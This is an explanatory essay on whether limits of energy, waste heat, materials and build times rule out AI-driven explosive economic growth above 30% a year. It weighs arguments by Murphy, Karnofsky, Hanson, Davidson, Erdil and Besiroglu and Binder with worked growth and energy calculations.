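# Physical limits as an objection to AI-driven explosive growth

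## What explosive growth is and where physical limits enter

Gross world product is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. The International Monetary Fund expects it to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027, after 3.5% in 2025 (Kurtenbach 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). Some economists and AI researchers think that AI able to do people's work could raise that rate about tenfold. They call growth above 30% a year explosive growth. One objection from physics is that energy, matter and Earth's capacity to shed heat are finite, so growth on that scale is either impossible or must stop almost as soon as it starts.

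Davidson (2021) used the 30% threshold in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grantmaker then known as Open Philanthropy. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, made the definition stricter by requiring gross world product to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. A world economy that halved in a war and grew by 40% the next year would not qualify. A single year above the threshold is enough, which matters a good deal for what a physical limit can rule out.

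At 3.1% growth a year, the world economy doubles in about 23 years, and at 30% it doubles in 2.6. Davidson's shorter companion essay, *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), illustrates the difference with the electrification of factories and homes in Britain and the United States, which took from 1880 to 1950 and would have taken seven years at ten times the pace.

Estimates of the likelihood of explosive growth vary widely. Davidson gave it at least a 10% chance by 2100, and Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. The experts in the growth survey that Davidson consulted were far more sceptical. They all thought it 90% likely that growth per person would average less than 5% a year to 2100, though they were not asked about advanced AI.

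### How AI could speed growth up

Economists usually treat output as the joint result of capital (machines and buildings), labour and technology. Growth is held back because a society can invest part of its output to get more capital but cannot get more workers in the same way. Davidson illustrates this by imagining that a billion excellent laptops are given to the workers who would gain most from them. Output would rise, but another billion would help less, and after ten billion a further billion would make little difference because nobody would be left to use them.

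Now suppose a machine can also do the job of the person at the laptop. The economy spends part of its output on computers and robots that do people's work. These raise output, which pays for more of them. Labour becomes what growth economists call "accumulable", meaning that more output brings more of it. Some of these machines do research, so the stock of ideas grows as well.

Ideas strengthen the loop because any number of factories can use the same solar panel design at once. If the economy doubled its factories and workers, output should roughly double with the same ideas and more than double with better ones. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

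Davidson thinks a similar loop ran through most of history, with people in the place of AI: more ideas meant more food, more food meant more people, and more people had more ideas. In the data Davidson uses, growth of gross world product first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% in 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But from about 1880, families in richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier. Extra output stopped producing extra people, and growth in output per person in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year. The ancient figures are uncertain, and Davidson accepts that they may also fit a single slow rise in growth around the Industrial Revolution. The case for explosive growth does not depend entirely on them, because the same feedback appears in models economists designed to explain twentieth-century growth, when machines in those models can replace workers.

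Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate for the US economy in which ideas get steadily harder to find, so doubling the research effort eventually raises the level of technology by only about 25%. Even so, if doubling the machines (AI workers included) doubles output by itself, the two effects together multiply output by about 2.5. The feedback is strong enough for increasing returns as long as doubling the machines alone multiplies output by more than about 1.6.

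They also show that explosive growth does not require increasing returns. In a simpler model that holds technology constant, growth exceeds 30% a year if the computing hardware needed to match one human worker costs about $15,000 and the economy saves about a fifth of its income, a rate that Western countries have reached in the past. The cost figure is a rough estimate based on the price of AI chips, an estimate of how much computation a brain performs, and the assumption that AI software can match the brain's efficiency.

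### Why some models reach infinity

In that simpler model growth is exponential: the percentage rate stays constant. Where returns are increasing, the percentage rate itself rises, and growth is super-exponential. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the mathematics for the capability of AI systems, and it carries over to output. Let A be the growing quantity and let

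dA/dt = kA^r,

where k and r are constants. If r equals 1, A grows exponentially. If r is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite at a definite, finite date.

A toy model by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, which Ord retells, helps explain this. AI researchers take two years to double the speed of the computers they run on. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months. Because each doubling takes half as long as the last, infinitely many fit into four years.

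Growth models that contain the AI loop often predict that output will become unbounded within a finite time. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) describes an economy in which data and capital feed each other. Either alone gives only finite growth, but together they produce this result. David Roodman, then Davidson's colleague, fitted a curve to about 12,000 years of gross world product and found that it reaches infinity by 2047. The economist Robert Solow had mocked such results in 1994 as claims that a quantity will exceed "any stated bound before Christmas".

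Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects growth to actually reach infinity. A curve can describe a process well across many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and then fail. An exponential curve, for example, describes the early growth of a population until crowding slows it. Ord also proves that if each trip round the feedback loop takes some minimum time, however short, growth can be super-exponential and still never reach infinity by any finite date. Davidson expects the loop to fizzle out once the economy is using its fixed stock of physical resources as well as possible. We therefore can't infer from the curve's absurd endpoint how far growth would get first. That depends partly on where the physical limits lie.

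### What compound growth does

Intuition is a poor guide to growth at 30% a year. The table compares it with growth at the IMF's figure for 2026.

| Years of growth | Output multiplies at 3.1% a year by | Output multiplies at 30% a year by |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 14 |
| 20 | 1.8 | 190 |
| 30 | 2.5 | 2,600 |
| 50 | 4.6 | 500,000 |

A quantity growing 30% a year reaches a limit F times its present level in ln F / ln 1.3 years, or about 8.8 years for each factor of ten. A limit a thousand times the present level is 26 years away, and one a million times the present level is only 53 years away.

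Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) apply the same reasoning to energy in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. The time to reach a fixed ceiling on energy use is inversely proportional to the growth rate and rises only with the logarithm of the ceiling. Even vast resources therefore delay the limit surprisingly little, and a tenfold error in estimating the ceiling moves the date by less than nine years.

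### Earth's energy balance

Humanity uses about 20 terawatts (TW, or trillions of watts) of power. Earth receives about 174,000 TW of sunlight. It reflects about 30% of that and absorbs the rest, about 122,000 TW, which is roughly 6,000 times what people use.

Earth can lose heat only by radiating it to space. If it takes in more heat than it radiates, it warms until the two rates match again. The rate at which it radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, which is measured from absolute zero. Suppose people released an extra 1,220 TW of heat, about 60 times their present energy use and 1% of the sunlight that Earth absorbs. Because of the fourth power, the absolute temperature would need to rise by only a quarter of 1%, or about 0.7 °C, before ice, clouds and water vapour respond to the warming.

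Nearly all the energy that people use ends up as waste heat, which better technology cannot eliminate. How much this warms the planet depends on the energy's source. Nachtrieb and Smith point out that fossil fuels and nuclear fusion add heat that was not already part of the flow from Sun to Earth to space. A solar panel on the ground mostly diverts sunlight that the ground would have absorbed anyway. Solar power on Earth therefore largely avoids the heat problem, but it can never exceed the sunlight that arrives. Fusion could exceed that limit for as long as its fuel lasted, but it would warm the planet.

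### Size, speed and energy use

The sunlight that reaches Earth and the heat that Earth can shed limit how large an economy on this planet can become, at a given use of energy per unit of output. Other limits apply to how fast the economy can grow, and they can bind when it is still tiny compared with any limit on its size. For example, mines take time to open and experiments take time to run. Davidson counts such bottlenecks among the strongest reasons to doubt explosive growth. The growth of energy systems is also limited by their energy payback time, which is how long they take to produce as much energy as was used to build them.

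Ord draws the same distinction for AI. A ceiling on capability flattens the growth curve, while a minimum time for each cycle of the feedback loop can turn accelerating growth into steady exponential growth, which may still be very fast. Those minimum times range from seconds, for redesigning the software around a model, to decades, for developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology.

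An economy could keep growing quickly even after its technology stops improving. Davidson considers an economy in which machines do every task and technology is as good as physics allows. Its growth rate is the share of output it reinvests, times the yearly output of each unit of capital, minus the rate at which capital wears out. In an invented example, each dollar of capital produces $1.20 a year, the economy reinvests 30% of its output, and 5% of its capital wears out annually, so it grows by 31% a year. It can keep growing at that rate until it runs short of energy or materials.

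Limits on energy are also not automatically limits on output. Gross world product measures value, and for this reason *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats physical expansion, in factories, infrastructure and goods, separately from GDP growth. Energy intensity is the energy used per unit of output. When it falls, output grows faster than energy use, which economists call decoupling. This has been happening for decades, but slowly. Nachtrieb and Smith give average growth in world energy use of 2.1% a year from 1964 to 2024, while the world economy has grown by about 3% a year since 1900. Because the periods differ, the gap of roughly one percentage point is only a rough guide. It is hard to know how large the gap would be if output grew by 30% a year. Energy use would grow by 29% a year if it still lagged by one point, but by about 21% if the ratio between the two growth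 rates stayed the same.

### The weak and strong forms of the objection

The weak form of the objection is that physics prevents explosive growth from lasting. The arithmetic makes this very hard to deny, at least for energy. Nachtrieb and Smith conclude that any sustained growth in energy demand would use up Earth's energy resources in a historically short time, and the physicist Tom Murphy and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, have made related arguments. To deny it for economic output as well, one would have to believe that output can keep decoupling from energy use forever. Davidson, in replying to objections, accepts that growth must eventually stop at physical limits.

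The strong form, that physics forbids explosive growth, needs much more support. It requires either a limit on size so close that the economy would hit it before growth reached 30%, or a limit on speed that keeps growth below 30% from the start. The weak form establishes neither. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition requires only one year of growth above the threshold, so the weak form could be correct and explosive growth could still happen. Erdil and Besiroglu complain that people who appeal to physical limits seldom convincingly estimate how much acceleration those limits would still allow.

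## The case that physical limits rule it out

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California San Diego, has made the most developed argument that physical limits will end economic growth. He argues that energy use cannot keep growing for long, and that output must stop growing soon after energy use does. If both claims are right, faster growth would reach its end sooner.

### Energy use and heat

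Energy use in the United States has grown by about 2.9% a year since 1650. In *Galactic-scale energy* (2011), Murphy lowers the rate to 2.3%, so that energy use rises tenfold each century, and starts from world energy use of 12 TW. Solar panels that covered all the land and converted 20% of the sunlight would supply about 7,000 TW, which demand would pass after 275 years. Perfect panels would delay that by 70 years and covering the oceans would add another 55, so after about 400 years demand would exceed all the sunlight available at Earth's surface. Collectors all around the Sun would postpone the limit to 1,350 years, and capturing the light of every star in the Milky Way would postpone it to 2,450.

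Murphy updated the calculation in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), an article in *Nature Physics*. Starting from 18 TW and growing 2.3% a year, energy demand passes the sunlight reaching Earth in just over 400 years and the Sun's whole output in 1,300. The dates barely change because, at that growth rate, a 50% higher starting figure brings each limit only 18 years closer.

Fusion could supply more, but waste heat would still set a limit. Murphy estimates Earth's surface temperature T, in kelvins, as

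T = [(S(1 − a) + p·e^(rt)) / 4σ]^(1/4) + 33.

Here S is the strength of sunlight above the atmosphere (1,360 watts per square metre), and a is the share that Earth reflects (about 0.29). p is humanity's energy use in 2000 divided by the area of Earth's disc, or about 0.1 watts per square metre. r is the growth rate, t is the number of years since 2000, and σ is the constant that links temperature to radiated heat. The extra 33 degrees account for the greenhouse effect. T reaches 373 kelvin, the boiling point of water, in just over 400 years. People would then be releasing about 260,000 TW of heat, roughly twice what Earth absorbs from the Sun.

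The formula is crude, but its main simplification makes it underestimate warming. It holds the greenhouse effect constant, although warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Earth would also become uninhabitable for people long before water boiled. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, reached a similar result for Earth-like planets in general. If energy use grows by about 1% a year, such a planet stops being habitable within roughly 1,000 years, whether the energy comes from its star or from the planet itself. Growth at that rate for 1,000 years multiplies energy use by about 21,000, which is close to the increase at which water boils in Murphy's formula, about 19,000 times energy use in the year 2000.

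Murphy does not offer this as a forecast. Past growth in energy use depended on a rising population and on fossil fuels, and neither can keep rising for centuries. Murphy expects growth in fossil fuel use to end within decades, and thinks it more realistic that total energy use will peak and then decline, possibly within decades too. A peak that early would be a serious obstacle to explosive growth this century. But the prediction of a peak is a judgement about fuels, materials and ecosystems, and does not follow from the heat calculation.

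### From energy to the economy

If energy use stops growing, output can grow only as long as energy intensity keeps falling. Murphy finds that it has fallen by about 1% a year. *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth* (2020) derives a ceiling on output from the energy use that would warm the planet by 7 °C. As the paper notes, this ceiling doesn't hold if the world decouples output from energy.

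In *Galactic scale energy Part 2* (2011), Murphy argues that efficiency gains cannot sustain growth for long. About two-thirds of the energy people use passes through heat engines, such as those in power stations and cars. An engine running between 1,500 K and room temperature can turn at most 80% of its heat into work, and power stations achieve 30–40%. Refrigerators and LED lamps are already within about a factor of three of their theoretical limits. Murphy guesses that the economy as a whole could double its efficiency, which would take 70 years at 1% a year. A fourfold improvement would take 140 years.

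These limits apply to particular tasks, but people can switch tasks. A video call can replace a flight without any improvement in aircraft engines. Murphy accepts this but replies that people will always need to eat, keep warm and move goods. As long as these activities make up some minimum share of the economy, switching cannot sustain growth forever.

In the 2022 article, Murphy uses an argument about prices to explain why physical resources must keep a minimum share of the economy. Murphy imagines that half of the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing. If output continues to grow by 2.3% a year, the physical half shrinks to 5% of the economy after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, energy and materials become almost free relative to incomes. Murphy thinks this is absurd, since everybody needs these things and their supply cannot grow. One person could afford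 to buy them all and then raise the price. Murphy concludes that their share of spending must level off, and the economy must level off with it. If the share settled at 25%, output would double after physical growth ended and then stop growing.

This argument is much weaker than the one about heat. Need alone does not make a thing expensive: everyone needs air, and it is free because there is more than enough of it. The economist Robin Hanson agrees with Murphy that growth cannot last forever but, in *Murphy on Growth Limits*, rejects the reasoning. Hanson uses a standard formula, known as Cobb-Douglas, for the value U that people get from energy E and everything else N:

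U = E^a N^(1−a),

where a is a constant between 0 and 1. In a competitive market, people spend the fraction a of their income on energy however large N becomes. Let a be 0.1, hold energy use constant and let N grow by 2.3% a year. Value then grows by about 2.1% a year without end, and energy still takes a tenth of all income. Energy never becomes absurdly cheap. Its price rises as fast as incomes do, and people are still better off each year.

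The real economy may not resemble this formula. Cobb-Douglas assumes that people can always make up for scarce energy with more of something else. In other standard formulas, they can do so only to a limited degree, so value approaches a ceiling however large N becomes, and energy takes a growing share of income. If the economy works that way, something like Murphy's conclusion holds. The objection therefore depends on how easily people can substitute other things for energy. No minimum is known for the energy needed to provide a service that people value, although thermodynamics sets one for heating a litre of water.

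### Can value grow without more energy or matter?

Economists often answer that quality can improve even when quantity cannot grow. In *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), Murphy reconstructs from memory a dinner conversation with an economist who gave this answer. The economist accepted a limit on energy use but suggested that people might enjoy virtual mansions, or that chefs might keep inventing better desserts from the same ingredients. Murphy replied that virtual worlds need powerful computers and that some people will always prefer real flowers.

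The point about flowers does not work because, as Hanson notes, if even a fixed fraction of people keep gaining exponentially, the average gain is exponential too. In an epilogue, Murphy concedes that life might keep improving for thousands of years at constant energy use, and that this would be a form of growth, but doubts that it could improve by 2% a year.

In *This Can't Go On* (2021), Holden Karnofsky calculates that if the economy grew 2% a year, it would be about 3 × 10^70 times its present size after 8,200 years. Even at the speed of light, nobody could reach another large galaxy in that time, and ours probably contains fewer than 10^70 atoms. Each atom would therefore have to support more than one economy the size of today's, and about six by Karnofsky's high estimate of the number of atoms.

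Karnofsky adapted this argument from Hanson's *Limits to growth* (2009). Hanson's version, which the Center on Long-Term Risk quotes in *The future of growth*, begins with a world economy that doubles every 15 years. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of 10^200 over 10,000 years.

Some readers of Karnofsky's essay gave the economist's answer that greater creativity could keep making life better without using more material. Karnofsky replied in *More on "multiple world-size economies per atom"*. Suppose the best second of your life were worth as much as everything the world now produces in a year. Suppose also that every atom in the galaxy were a person living through a year in which every second was that good. Growth of 2% a year would reach that level of value in about 9,000 years. (Karnofsky gives 9,150, after counting ten times too many seconds in a year, but the error doesn't affect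 the argument.) After another 1,200 years of growth, each of those lives would have to be about 20 billion times better still.

Hanson makes a similar point about virtual worlds. If their designs improved by 4% a year, they would be a billion times better after 529 years. A person offered a one in two billion chance of the later design should then be willing to risk losing half the value of the present one. People do not seem to care that much about differences in design. Hanson himself expects growth to end because returns to everything, including better designs, eventually diminish steeply.

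These arguments make thousands of years of steady growth look very unlikely, but they rest on intuitions about what people could value. Karnofsky says the argument "was never meant to be a mathematical proof". A commenter in an online discussion of *This Can't Go On* reported that nearly everyone they had asked shared the intuition about atoms, and knew of only one exception, the economist Bryan Caplan. The commenter added that a shared intuition does not show where the physical limit lies.

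Karnofsky's essay argues against the assumption that growth of a few per cent a year is normal and will continue, not against explosive growth. Since such growth cannot continue for long by historical standards, Karnofsky thinks we should take seriously that growth may fade, end in a catastrophe, or accelerate until it meets its limits. An economy that doubled every year could continue for at most about 250 years before it reached the limit in the atom argument, and one that doubled every month could continue for about 20. These are loose upper bounds, because an economy confined to Earth would meet the limits on energy and heat far earlier. Still, anyone who uses Karnofsky's argument to dismiss explosive growth has to explain why growth could not speed up before it met those limits.

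### Versions aimed at AI

At 2.3% annual growth, Murphy's limits are centuries away. Nachtrieb and Smith put them much closer by using a growth rate taken from AI. They calculate that Earth's surface would reach 100 °C once energy use had grown about 22,000-fold. Energy use would grow that much in 1,000 years at 1% a year, or in 67 years at 15%.

Nachtrieb and Smith start from 633 exajoules a year, or 20 TW, which they get by adding up the world's production of coal, oil, gas and uranium. A commentator in *The Kelvin Limit* (2026) mistook this for the energy use of data centres alone. The 15% is the recent growth rate of electricity demand from data centres, which by their estimate used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Total world energy demand grew by 1.3% in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Global energy demand growth was met by diverse range of sources*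 (2026).

So the calculation applies the growth rate of data centres, a tiny sector, to all energy use. The agency reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* (2026) that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, which is an average of about 0.055 TW. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, data centres growing at 15% a year would take about 39 years to reach the 20 TW from which the calculation starts, so the boiling point would be about 106 years away.

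Even that assumes that data centres could keep growing at the same pace after becoming larger than the rest of the energy system. Nachtrieb and Smith mention several things that might slow their growth, including higher energy prices, more efficient hardware and a shortage of training data. Their paper also includes a simulation that avoids the mismatch by letting AI's energy demand grow by 15% a year and all other demand by 2%. In it, solar panels cover Earth's land surface by about 2100.

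The 67-year figure is wrong as a forecast from present trends, but it is more useful as an estimate of what would happen if AI caused explosive growth. In that case, the whole world's energy use might well grow by 15% a year or more, and the heat limit would be decades away instead of centuries. But by the time the world reached that limit, it would be using thousands of times as much energy as it does today.

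Another version of the objection concerns efficiency. When AI becomes more efficient, it becomes cheaper, so people use more of it. Economists call this the rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox when the extra use outweighs the saving. The economist Carsten Herrmann-Pillath relies on the paradox in *On the thermodynamic limits to AI-powered economic growth* (2025), which concludes that AI cannot trigger explosive growth because thermodynamic constraints tighten too quickly.

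Herrmann-Pillath adds that computation unavoidably uses energy. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature, and real computers always release more. Faster innovation would also use more materials, because companies would replace phones and other products more often.

AI's record so far supports the claim about rebound. The International Energy Agency estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. Newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text generation.

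But the same figures count against Herrmann-Pillath's conclusion. If each task needs a tenth of the energy and total energy use rises by half, AI can do fifteen times as many tasks of the same kind. Rebound may keep efficiency from reducing energy use, but it does not prevent output from growing faster than energy use.

Landauer's principle does not show that physical limits rule out explosive growth. Today's computers release orders of magnitude more heat than the minimum it sets, as Zhu and Zhu (2026) note in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, so engineers could make them far more efficient without approaching that minimum. To rule out explosive growth, Herrmann-Pillath would need to estimate how close the constraints are, and the essay contains no such estimate.

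Zhu and Zhu expect heat to become the main bottleneck for AI in the coming decades if computing keeps growing exponentially. A rough check suggests that this is possible, but only if the growth lasts extraordinarily long. If data centres' electricity use kept growing by 17% a year, as it did in 2025, they would be releasing 1,220 TW of heat after about 64 years, enough to warm Earth by about 0.7 °C. At 50% a year, they would reach that level after about 25 years.

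The two authors also think that AI could save energy elsewhere. For example, calculating the best route for a cargo ship uses far less energy than it saves in fuel. In their model, total energy use falls at first as AI makes production more efficient. It then rises past its original level as AI-run production expands, unless society limits the expansion. The model is only a sketch, since they chose its turning points for illustration rather than estimating them from data.

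The International Energy Agency estimates that faster economic growth due to AI would raise world energy demand in 2035 by only 1–4%, because most of the extra growth would come from knowledge-intensive services and rich countries, where output needs relatively little extra energy. The estimate is a poor guide to explosive growth, because an economy that grew by 30% a year by building factories, robots and computers would probably need much more energy for each extra dollar of output.

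## The reply that the limits are too distant to matter this century

People who take explosive growth seriously mostly accept that limits on energy and heat will eventually end it. They reply that today's economy is so far below those limits that it could grow explosively for decades before reaching them.

Davidson applies this reply to growth models in which output reaches infinity, arguing that they may be informative until the economy nears its physical limits. Davidson gives more weight to bottlenecks that could keep growth below 30% from the start, including slow mines and experiments, regulation, and the time people need to adjust to new technology. Davidson thinks there is a less than 50% chance that a bottleneck prevents 30% growth, but admits to having spent very little time on the question.

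Several observations support that estimate. The rewards for removing bottlenecks would be enormous, and only one country would need to remove them. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, about a third of the explosive rate. Some companies already grow by 30% a year. Bacteria can double every ten minutes in ideal conditions, so it is physically possible for at least some complex systems to copy themselves very quickly. But none of these cases closely resembles a whole economy at the frontier of technology. China could copy methods that richer countries had already developed, and laboratory bacteria are supplied with food.

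### How much room is left

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate how far the economy is from physical limits. Humanity's energy use equals about 0.01% of the sunlight that reaches Earth. They also think fundamental physics would allow about 10^40 computing operations a year on this planet. If a virtual worker needs about 10^23 operations a year, their rough figure for a human brain, that is enough for 10^17 workers, or more than ten million times the present population. If each worker also has to use as much energy as an average person does today, there is room for growth of only three to four orders of magnitude.

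They don't show how they arrived at 10^40, but a rough check suggests it is plausible. All the sunlight that reaches Earth in a year carries about 5.5 × 10^24 joules, which allows 5.5 × 10^-16 joules per operation. That is about 190,000 times the minimum energy for erasing one bit at room temperature, and about 700 times less than AI hardware uses now. The figure for current hardware is based on a server described in Damon Binder's essay series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), which draws 12 kilowatts and performs about 3 × 10^16 operations a second. Even with servers like that, the same sunlight could run about 10^14 virtual workers, more than 10,000 times the present population.

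Erdil and Besiroglu rate it "very unlikely" that fundamental limits would block explosive growth, but only "unlikely" that scarce inputs such as land and energy would. No technology could overcome a fundamental limit, such as the speed of light, but they can't think of a plausible way for one to stop growth early. An input can become scarce long before the economy reaches such a limit, if the economy can't expand the input's supply fast enough or make do with less. Doubling the number of machines would then raise output by less than a factor of two. They accept that theory alone can't settle whether output would still rise by more than the factor of about 1.6 that accelerating growth requires.

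They base their starting estimate on history since the beginning of farming. Over that time, growth has sped up by about one and a half orders of magnitude and met one new bottleneck, when population stopped rising with output. A simple statistical rule then gives a probability of 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40%, that another bottleneck appears before growth speeds up another tenfold. Their final estimate is substantially lower, partly because a rapidly growing stock of AI workers could produce explosive growth for a while even if other inputs were scarce. A single past bottleneck is very weak evidence either way.

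Their discussion of scarce inputs uses different energy figures, with 4.4 × 10^16 watts of sunlight reaching Earth and 4 × 10^13 watts in use. On those figures, energy use could grow about 1,100-fold. Both figures look wrong. About 1.74 × 10^17 watts arrive and people use about 2 × 10^13, so energy use could grow about 8,700-fold, or eight times as much. Their figure for sunlight is almost exactly a quarter of the correct one. They may have multiplied the average sunlight per square metre over the whole globe, day and night, by the area of Earth's disc, which is a quarter of the globe's surface.

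The mistakes make their case look weaker than it is but hardly affect the conclusion, because land is scarcer than energy in this calculation. Built-up areas cover about 1.5 million of the 100 million square kilometres of habitable land, so they could expand by nearly two orders of magnitude. Erdil and Besiroglu conclude that this would allow explosive growth even if the economy never used land or energy more efficiently, as long as the transition to full automation took 20 years or less.

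Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil has since given about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion that produces AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. These forecasts are about AI, not economic growth, but they make it harder to claim that the limits are too distant to matter this century. If output grew by 30% a year from 2040 and energy use kept pace, three to four orders of magnitude of headroom would run out between 2066 and 2075, after decades of explosive growth but well before 2100.

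### How quickly machines could build more machines

An economy far from its physical limits might still be unable to grow quickly. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Rose Hadshar, estimates how long robots able to do all physical work would take to double in number. It uses two methods, both of which assume today's physical technology and plentiful AI to control the machines.

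US manufacturing produces about half a dollar of value a year for each dollar of physical capital. If it made only physical capital, the stock would double in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. The other estimate starts with a robot that costs $100,000, works day and night, and is twice as productive per hour as an average worker. At US manual wages of about $40,000 a year, it does $240,000 worth of work a year, so it pays for itself in five months. Building new factories that fast would be expensive, which raises the estimate to between one and two years. Savings on human office work lower it to about one year.

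A doubling time of one year means growth of 100% a year. But the two researchers call the essay a rough research note, and its appendix ends with a vaguer estimate, "on the order of a few years". The difference matters because growth of 30% a year means doubling in 2.6 years.

Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), does a similar calculation with data on 398 US industries. The two results agree, but they are less independent than they look, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the approach used in its first estimate.

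Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, explains the method. Input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, record what each industry buys from every other. Other official data show how much equipment and how many buildings each industry holds and how fast they wear out. Suppose that every industry grows at the same rate g and that nobody consumes anything. Output then has three uses:

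x = Ax + Dx + gBx.

Here x lists the yearly output of each industry. For each dollar of output, A gives the inputs an industry uses up, D the spending needed to replace worn-out capital, and B the capital it must hold. Solving for g gives the fastest rate at which the industries together can keep copying themselves. With only one industry, g equals (1 − A − D)/B. If each dollar of output takes 50 cents of inputs, 10 cents of replacement spending and 50 cents of capital held, g is 0.8 a year. Because g compounds continuously, this means growth of about 123% over a year.

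Real economies grow far more slowly because they consume most of what they produce and lack workers for extra factories. Binder replaces the workers with data centres and $30,000 robots. The table converts the results into yearly percentages. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Plants used as they are today | Plants running around the clock, with normal stoppages |
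|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 84% | 134% |
| Robots and computers have to be built | 75% | 120% |
| Mining and fossil fuels become more expensive | 67% | 101% |
| Equipment takes a month to come into use, buildings six months | 57% | 80% |
| People consume part of the output | 26% | 38% |

Consumption lowers growth by more than any of the physical adjustments. The last row uses a standard economic model of saving, in which people reinvest about half of what the economy could put into growth. If plants are used as they are today, this puts a fully automated economy just below the threshold for explosive growth. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives reasons to expect more saving, since firms and countries that reinvested more would soon overtake the rest.

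The percentages also apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of US output today and would make up 17% in that mix. Binder estimates that total production would take several years to double at first. Electricity generation would double in about four years, or 19% growth a year, then double again in two more years.

Delays between making a machine and using it become a bigger obstacle as growth speeds up. A later part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* illustrates this with an economy in which capital produces k times its own value in new capital each year, and new capital takes τ years to come into use. Its growth rate satisfies

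g = k·e^(−gτ).

If k is 1 and the delay is half a year, g is 0.70. Making capital ten times as productive would raise g only to about 2.65. But delays would have to be very long to prevent explosive growth. If k is 1, growth stays above 30% a year unless the delay exceeds about five years.

All of this assumes the production methods of 2017, which suit an economy where labour is expensive. If labour were cheap, it would make sense to use more workers and fewer machines, as American factories did in 1947, and to build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. Binder allows for such changes and gives a central estimate that the economy could double in four to eight months. This estimate relies on much less certain assumptions, such as how easily each industry could replace machines with workers.

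### Why energy is the tightest constraint

An automated economy would not need offices, canteens or payroll departments. Binder excludes these and assumes that plants run around the clock, which gives a maximum growth rate of 1.15 a year, or 216%. Construction delays lower it to 0.88, or 141%. If the economy runs on electricity from solar farms like today's instead of fossil fuels, the maximum before construction delays is 0.48, or 62%.

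Binder looks for the industry that most limits growth by calculating how long each one takes to produce as much of its own product as was used, directly and through its suppliers, to make its equipment. Oil and gas extraction takes 41 days, electricity generation 30, steel 18 and computing 10. If solar farms generate the electricity, the time for electricity generation rises to about 570 days, while the times for steel and computing hardly change. A solar farm needs no fuel, but nearly all the energy it needs must be used before it produces any.

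An energy system with a payback time of T years grows at a continuously compounded rate of 1/T per year if all its energy goes into building more. A payback time of 570 days allows growth of up to 89% a year. Growth of 30% a year requires a payback time of no more than 3.8 years, and today's solar farms are well below that. But to grow that fast, they would have to devote about 41% of their electricity to their own expansion.

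Even if energy were free, the supply of machine tools and steel would limit the fossil-fuelled economy to a maximum growth rate of about 1.5 a year, up from 1.15.

Binder also asks how short the payback time could become, and sketches a solar power system designed to be copied quickly. Today's panels last 25 years or more, and most of their material is there for durability. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that lasts one year is good enough. Binder's panel is a thin plastic film that machines unroll across the ground and staple down. It contains two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light well even when very thin. Batteries made mostly of iron ore store energy for the night, and aluminium cables carry the power 1,000 km.

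This system takes about 0.90 megajoules to build for each watt of power it delivers on average. One watt supplies 0.0864 megajoules a day, so the system produces the energy used to build it in 0.90/0.0864, or 10.4, days. If that energy were the only constraint on growth, the system could double in about a week. Binder then adds the energy needed to build the factories and the time needed to process materials and construct plants, which raises the doubling time to 16 days. Even with delays of up to 12 days at every step in the supply chain, the various designs double in ten days to a month.

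Nobody has built such a system, and Binder developed the design with the help of an AI model. The design requires abundant robot labour and large-scale production of perovskite cells that last a year outdoors. The batteries depend on a catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours. The result does not depend heavily on any single component, because the energy required is spread over many of them. But it covers only energy, and Binder accepts that robots and computer chips, which have much longer supply chains, might be a tighter constraint.

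Materials would become a problem as the system grew. At 100 TW, about five times humanity's present energy use, it would need more iodine and caesium than the world's known reserves hold (the deposits companies can profitably mine today). Seawater contains far more iodine, but extracting it costs more, and other designs might do without caesium. Tin would run short before 1,000 TW. Copper reserves would run out at about 1,100 TW, although aluminium can replace copper in many uses. Binder expects copper to become a real constraint only once panels cover most of the land, at around 6,000 TW, but that estimate relies on deposits nobody has found yet.

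These figures cover one generation of equipment, which lasts a year. While the system doubles every few weeks, last year's panels are a negligible share of the total. Once growth slows, the economy would have to recycle nearly everything or mine the same amount again every year.

### Possible speed and likely speed

Binder's growth rates measure physical output, and Binder does not try to convert them to GDP. When machines make more machines, their prices collapse, so physical output might double while the measured value of the economy grows much less. An economy could therefore pass Binder's test and still fall short of 30% growth in gross world product.

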